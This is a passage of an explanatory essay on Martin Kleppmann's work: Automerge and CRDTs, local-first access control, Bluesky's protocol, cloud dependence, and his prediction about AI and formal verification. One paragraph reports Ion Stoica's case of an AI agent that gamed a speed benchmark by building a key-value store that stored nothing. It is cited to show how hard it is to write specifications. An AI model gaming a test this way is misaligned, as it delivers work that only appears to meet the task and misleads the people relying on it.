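The prototypes ran on Automerge, an open-source CRDT library that grew out of the JSON research. Kleppmann (2018) introduced it in a talk that July as a JavaScript library for merging changes from different devices. He wanted it to be good enough for real products, unlike much research code. In 2019, however, he and his co-authors still advised against using it in place of an established product.

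The main obstacle was the history that CRDTs keep. In PushPin, Automerge stored every edit, down to single keystrokes, and the prototype soon became slow and used a lot of memory and disk space. The developers could not just delete old edits, because somebody might reconnect after six months with changes that depended on them. At about 100 bytes per keystroke, a document that took 100,000 keystrokes to write needs 10 megabytes, though the text alone would fill a few tens of kilobytes. By mid-2019 Kleppmann had a prototype that compressed the history to about 1.7 bytes per edit, or 170 kilobytes for the same document. He warned that the figure might change because the experiments were not finished.

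In 2023 the Automerge developers released version 2.0, rewritten from JavaScript into Rust, a language that produces faster programs. Kleppmann reported "huge performance improvements" but gave no measurements. The difficult merging code now existed only once, and programmers could call it from web pages, iPhone and Android apps, and programs in several other languages. A companion library, Automerge-Repo, handled saving documents and sending changes over a network, which developers had previously had to work out for themselves. By the end of that year Kleppmann only advised the project and no longer wrote code for it. Alex Good maintained it full-time, paid by sponsors and by Kleppmann's supporters on Patreon.

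In April 2025, Kleppmann and Joseph Gentle published Eg-walker, an algorithm that takes a different approach to reducing the overhead of keeping history. It stores the editing history on disk but normally keeps only the plain text in memory. It doesn't build the extra data that a CRDT needs until it has to merge edits that people made independently. Most of the time one person is typing and there is nothing to merge, so opening and editing a document takes much less work. The algorithm handles text but not the nested lists and maps that Automerge supports.

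Some features that seemed simple turned out to be hard. A program can move a list item by deleting it and inserting it again in the new place, but if two users move the same item this way while offline, each creates a new copy with its own identifier, and the merged list contains the item twice. One of Kleppmann's students, Liangrun Da, designed a proper move operation for Automerge in 2023, and another, Leo Stewen, worked on undo. At the start of 2024, the move operation was still not fully part of the library. The 2019 essay also raised the questions of how people with different versions of an application could share a document when no central database defines its format, and what it means to "stop sharing" a document already on someone else's computer. The second question led to later work on access control.

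In *Student Projects*, Kleppmann writes that Automerge "powers a growing number of production collaboration tools", but he names none of them and gives no figures. There is better evidence that the idea of local-first software spread. By the end of 2023, he could list 13 products and startups that advertised themselves as local-first, an online community with more than 1,600 members, and around 100 academic citations of the essay. Many of the products used technology other than Automerge, and a product described as local-first may not meet all seven ideals. He now writes that he coined the term, but in his review of 2023 he credited himself "together with some colleagues from Ink & Switch", which better fits an essay with four authors.

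## Current work at Cambridge and his prediction about AI and formal verification

Kleppmann is an associate professor at the University of Cambridge, where he teaches distributed systems and cryptography. He is the principal lecturer for *Concurrent and Distributed Systems*, a 16-hour course for second-year undergraduates. The course begins with programs that share one computer's memory and can block each other forever, and ends with replicas and CRDTs. Its reading list includes the second edition of his book.

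At the start of 2024, Kleppmann wrote that the department wanted a new master's module from him and that he planned to base it on cryptographic protocols. He and Daniel Hugenroth now teach *Cryptography and Protocol Engineering* at the University of Cambridge to at most 16 students. The students write a secure messaging protocol from scratch, then a program for private information retrieval, which lets people search a database without revealing what they are looking for. The course is meant to show them that "cryptography is not magic" and why they should normally use a vetted library instead of their own code.

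In June 2026 Kleppmann and Jessica Man published a method for reporting the carbon emissions of cloud computing so that others can verify the figures cryptographically. Gergely Orosz, who interviewed Kleppmann that April for the podcast The Pragmatic Engineer, mentions related work on making supply chains more transparent without exposing sensitive data. Kleppmann still asks readers of his blog posts for support on Patreon.

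### Removing a member without a server

When someone edits a Google Doc, a server checks whether they have permission. Local-first software can't depend on a server for this. According to *GUARDTs* (Kuessner, Mogk and colleagues, 2026), Automerge by default lets every replica read and write everything. In his 2025 Rotterdam keynote, *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and Local-first Access Control*, Kleppmann described storing the list of authorised users in a CRDT too, so that each device can check permissions for itself. But devices receive changes to the list at different times, and some may be Byzantine, meaning they could behave in any way, including maliciously.

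In an example from Kuessner and colleagues, Alice shares with Bob a plan for inspecting an industrial plant. Bob lets Eve, an engineer at the plant, edit the entry for one valve. Then somebody steals Eve's tablet, and Alice cancels Eve's permission while edits are still coming from the tablet. The other devices have to determine which of these edits to accept.

To do so, they need to know what each device had seen when it made a change. Every change therefore carries its author's signature and the hashes (short fingerprints computed from data) of the latest changes the author had received. Those changes contain the hashes of earlier ones, so nobody can alter an old change without breaking the links that lead back to it. This makes it possible to guarantee that honest replicas end up the same whatever the dishonest ones send. Kleppmann and Heidi Howard wrote about this guarantee, called Byzantine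 eventual consistency, in 2020.

The tablet made three edits:

- Alice had received one edit before she cancelled the permission. The hashes in her cancellation lead back to it, so every device can see that it came earlier, and it stays.
- The tablet made another edit before hearing of the cancellation, and Alice had not received that edit either. Other devices may apply it for a while, but they undo it when the cancellation reaches them.
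- The tablet made the last edit after receiving the cancellation. The edit contains the cancellation's hash, so every honest device rejects it.

The edit that the devices undo may be one Eve made just before the theft. But a thief could make a new edit look just as old by leaving out the cancellation's hash. Nobody else can tell the two apart, so Kuessner and colleagues reject both. An honest user who was offline can therefore lose work, which local-first software otherwise tries to prevent. The tablet also keeps whatever it has already downloaded. The 2019 essay on local-first software asked what it means to "stop sharing" a document. Here it means only that the person receives no later changes.

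Eve had no power to remove Alice in return. But in a group with several administrators, two can remove each other at the same time. In his keynote, Kleppmann discussed ranking people by seniority, a rule Dougal (2026) sets out in *ERA*. The group's creator has rank 1, anyone added by a person of rank *i* has rank *i* + 1, and hashes break ties. If two removals conflict, the one made by the more senior person takes effect first and invalidates the other.

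Kegan Dougal, who works on the messaging system Matrix at the company Element, objects that this makes the senior administrator impossible to remove. Suppose Alice created the group and added Bob, and Bob removes her because an attacker controls her phone. The attacker can use her phone to remove Bob, leaving out the hash of Bob's change so that the two removals appear simultaneous. Alice's removal of Bob is then placed first because she outranks him, which means Bob no longer has the authority to remove her, and she is back in the group.

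According to Dougal, no rule that uses only the recorded history can solve this, because two honest administrators who really acted at the same time would leave an identical record. He proposes that an arbiter, a participant everyone trusts, periodically publish which changes it has seen. Devices process those changes before any that arrive later, so a backdated removal comes too late. People can keep working while they wait for the arbiter, but the group again depends on one trusted party. Kleppmann's log-based design had a similar difficulty with unique usernames.

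Ink & Switch, which is developing Keyhive, an access-control system for Automerge, also lists mutual removals and backdated changes among the "tricky situations". The problem matters more as local-first software spreads beyond small teams whose members know each other. In the abstract of *Keynote*, a talk in Rome, Kleppmann (2026) wrote that practical systems must tolerate software run by users who may be malicious.

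### Bluesky and dependence on American cloud companies

Kleppmann also advises Bluesky, a social network that began as a Twitter project, announced in 2019, to design an open protocol that Twitter and other apps would use. Jay Graber became the project's leader in 2021 and made it an independent company. In *Mitigating Geopolitical Risks with Local-First Software and atproto*, a keynote at QCon London in March 2026, Kleppmann said that Graber approached him early in 2022 and that he has since spent about an hour a week talking to the team. He has "not written a single line of code" for Bluesky, but he is the first author of a 2024 paper on its protocol, the AT Protocol. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, Bluesky built its own app, which had about 43 million users by the time of the talk.

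People who leave a social network usually lose their username, followers and posts. With the AT Protocol they can take these to another provider. A personal data server stores everything a user does, including posting, liking and following, as entries in that user's own repository. A public directory lists each user's permanent ID, public key and current server. To change provider, the user moves the repository to a new server and updates the server address in the directory. Other people's follows and replies still work because they refer to the permanent ID.

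Each reply is stored in its writer's repository, so an app cannot show a conversation by reading only one repository. A relay collects new entries from all the servers into a single stream, and a program called an AppView uses it to build an index of replies, likes and followers. Anyone can build a rival AppView from the same public data. The system closely resembles the design in Kleppmann's 2014 talk on databases, in which programs compute views from a log of facts, but competing companies can run its parts.

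The directory is still centralised, because everyone has to agree on where a user's data is. Kleppmann said that it could withhold entries or return old ones but could not forge them, because they are signed, and that anyone can keep a full copy. Bluesky has also moved the directory's operation to a Swiss non-profit. He acknowledged that the vast majority of users still have their data on Bluesky's own servers, but argued that their freedom to leave keeps the company honest. How well this works depends on the alternatives. Rival providers exist for every part of the system, but they have yet to show that they could take in a large share of 43 million people.

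Kleppmann's wider subject at QCon was Europe's dependence on American cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have about 70 per cent of the European cloud market, while the largest European providers have about 2 per cent each. In 2025, after the United States imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court, the court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email account, though Microsoft denied suspending services to the court. Using a data centre in Europe may not help, because Microsoft has said it would comply with American legal demands for data held there. Servers can also become military targets. InfoQ's *QCon London 2026* (2026) notes that Iranian drones attacked three Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates two weeks before the talk. Kleppmann thought a major conflict between Europe and the United States very unlikely, but he wanted Europe to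 prepare for being locked out of American cloud services because the damage would be so great.

His answer was to make providers interchangeable, as standard screw threads did for manufacturers in the nineteenth century. Companies can write their software for interfaces that several providers support. Kafka's interface is one, because competing systems have copied it, though LinkedIn is replacing Kafka itself. Social networks can use the AT Protocol, and documents can be local-first. He did not expect most people to run their own servers, saying that "life is too short to be a sysadmin" unless you enjoy it or it's your job.

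Kleppmann said a company could store its data with several cloud providers at once or just make sure it could switch providers, and that the first option costs more. But only the first protects against the sudden lockout he described, because a company can't move data it can no longer reach. Local-first software does better, because users already hold the main copy. However, he excluded bank balances and warehouse stock, which need one authoritative record, and losing access to banks would harm a country sooner than losing access to shared documents.

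### The prediction

In *Prediction*, a blog post of 8 December, Kleppmann (2025) wrote that AI will bring formal verification into the mainstream of software engineering. He first described how expensive verification has been. The best-known verified program is seL4, the core of an operating system. In 2009 it consisted of 8,700 lines of C, and proving it correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof in Isabelle, or half a day's work and 23 lines of proof per line of code. Kleppmann guessed that only a few hundred people in the world could write such proofs. For most software, bugs cost less than the proofs that would prevent them, and users bear much of the cost of bugs.

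He expected large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, to change this. They were already becoming good at writing proofs with expert guidance, and he thought the work might become fully automatic "in the next few years".

AI would also increase the demand for proofs. Somebody has to check AI-written code, and people who do it carefully by hand "don't save much time overall", Kleppmann wrote in *AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, the email announcing the post. He would rather have the AI prove its code correct, and would then prefer that code to a human's.

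LLMs make things up, which is dangerous in most uses but much less so when they write proofs, because a proof assistant rejects invalid proofs and the AI has to try again. The proof checker is small, and Kleppmann considered it virtually impossible to get a false proof past it. Programmers could then describe what they wanted, let the AI write both the program and its proof, and never read the code, just as they don't read the machine code a compiler produces.

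The checker establishes only that the program meets its specification. Kleppmann acknowledged that the difficulty would move to defining the specification, asking "how do you know that the properties that were proved" are the ones you cared about. Writing a specification still takes expertise, but he thought it far quicker than writing a proof by hand. AI could help translate between ordinary and formal language, though some subtleties might be lost, a risk he called manageable.

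### Stating what the program should do

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was more worried about this in an October 2026 talk, summarised in Metadata's *HPTS 2026 (Day 1)* (2026). His team had asked an AI agent to build the fastest possible key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a label and returns it on request. One version ran six times faster than any before it. The speed test generated its values from their labels with a fixed formula, and the agent exploited this by building a database that stored nothing and recalculated each value when asked. Stoica argued that people always intend more than they write down, and that few would think to specify that a database must store data.

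Murat Demirbas, who writes the Metadata blog and has long promoted formal methods, replied that he certainly would. He said it would be among the first things he wrote, because a specification consists largely of things people usually leave unsaid because they seem obvious. His reply is a good defence of specialists, but Kleppmann's prediction concerns ordinary engineers, most of whom have never written a formal specification. They would have to learn to write down what seems obvious before they could safely stop reading the code.

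A correct specification can also rest on false assumptions about the world. Stoica's example was an American radar station in Greenland that reported a massive missile attack in October 1960. Its signal was bouncing off the rising moon, which nobody had allowed for. The faulty CRDT algorithms with machine-checked proofs failed for a similar reason.

### What has happened since

Jiale Lao of Cornell, who spoke at the same event as Stoica, is trying to get AI to write a database and prove that it meets a mathematical specification of SQL, the standard query language. This is close to Kleppmann's vision, and by October 2026 about 75 per cent of the proof was complete, according to Metadata. Carsten Binnig of the Technical University of Darmstadt, another speaker, presented databases that AI builds for a single customer's needs in ten hours, for $140 each. He checks their answers against those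 of DuckDB, an existing database. Lao objected that even DuckDB sometimes returns wrong results. Kleppmann was right that AI-written code needs checking, but many companies may decide that a test like Binnig's, which is cheaper than proof, is good enough.

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who teaches formal methods, took this view in July. He said full verification is overkill for most AI-written code, according to YouTube Summaries' *Formal methods, TLA+ and what AI can't specify* (2026). He favoured lighter techniques such as property-based testing, in which a computer generates many inputs and checks that a stated property holds for each. He was about to join Antithesis, a company that sells automated testing, so he had a commercial interest in favouring testing.

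The clearest growth has been in TLA+, a language for describing how a system may move from one state to the next. Software can then search a design's possible sequences of events for one that breaks a rule. TLA+ rose from 208th to 89th in a ranking of languages on GitHub within a year, according to Demirbas's *TLA+'s sudden rise to stardom* (Metadata, 2026). Boris Cherny, creator of the coding tool Claude Code, described using TLA+ to find hidden bugs. Demirbas attributes the rise to the causes Kleppmann had named: engineers are shipping large amounts of AI-generated code that they haven't reviewed carefully, and LLMs have made formal methods much easier to use.

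However, engineers mostly use TLA+ to check a design, and as Demirbas acknowledges, they can get the design right and still make mistakes when they turn it into code. The spread of TLA+ shows that more programmers are willing to write formal specifications, which Kleppmann's prediction requires. It doesn't show that they are proving their programs correct, let alone that they can stop reading the code.

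Jacob, Stuber and Hartenstein (2026) note in *Towards System-Oriented Formal Verification of Local-First Access Control* that Matrix and Keyhive both rely on informal specifications and unverified code for local-first access control. Matrix recently had to deal with an algorithm that violated one of its security rules, and the researchers think formal methods could have caught the problem early. They have verified a simplified algorithm of their own but don't yet know whether their approach will work for the real systems.

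In the April interview with Orosz, Kleppmann said again that LLMs increase the need for proofs, because people use them to produce so much code without reading it closely. But he said only that verification "could become more important", whereas in December he had called it "likely to go mainstream in the foreseeable future". This is weak evidence that he had changed his mind, since it was one cautious remark in a conversation.

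Neither version has a deadline, and he did not say how many programmers would have to use formal verification for it to count as mainstream. He gave a rough timeframe only for the full automation of proofs, which he imagined within "the next few years". He also suspected that the main obstacle would soon be persuading people that the methods had become practical. Demirbas saw some sign of this at a TLA+ workshop in May 2026. Attendance was still low, although almost everyone who came could model part of a real project from work with an LLM's help on their first day with the language.
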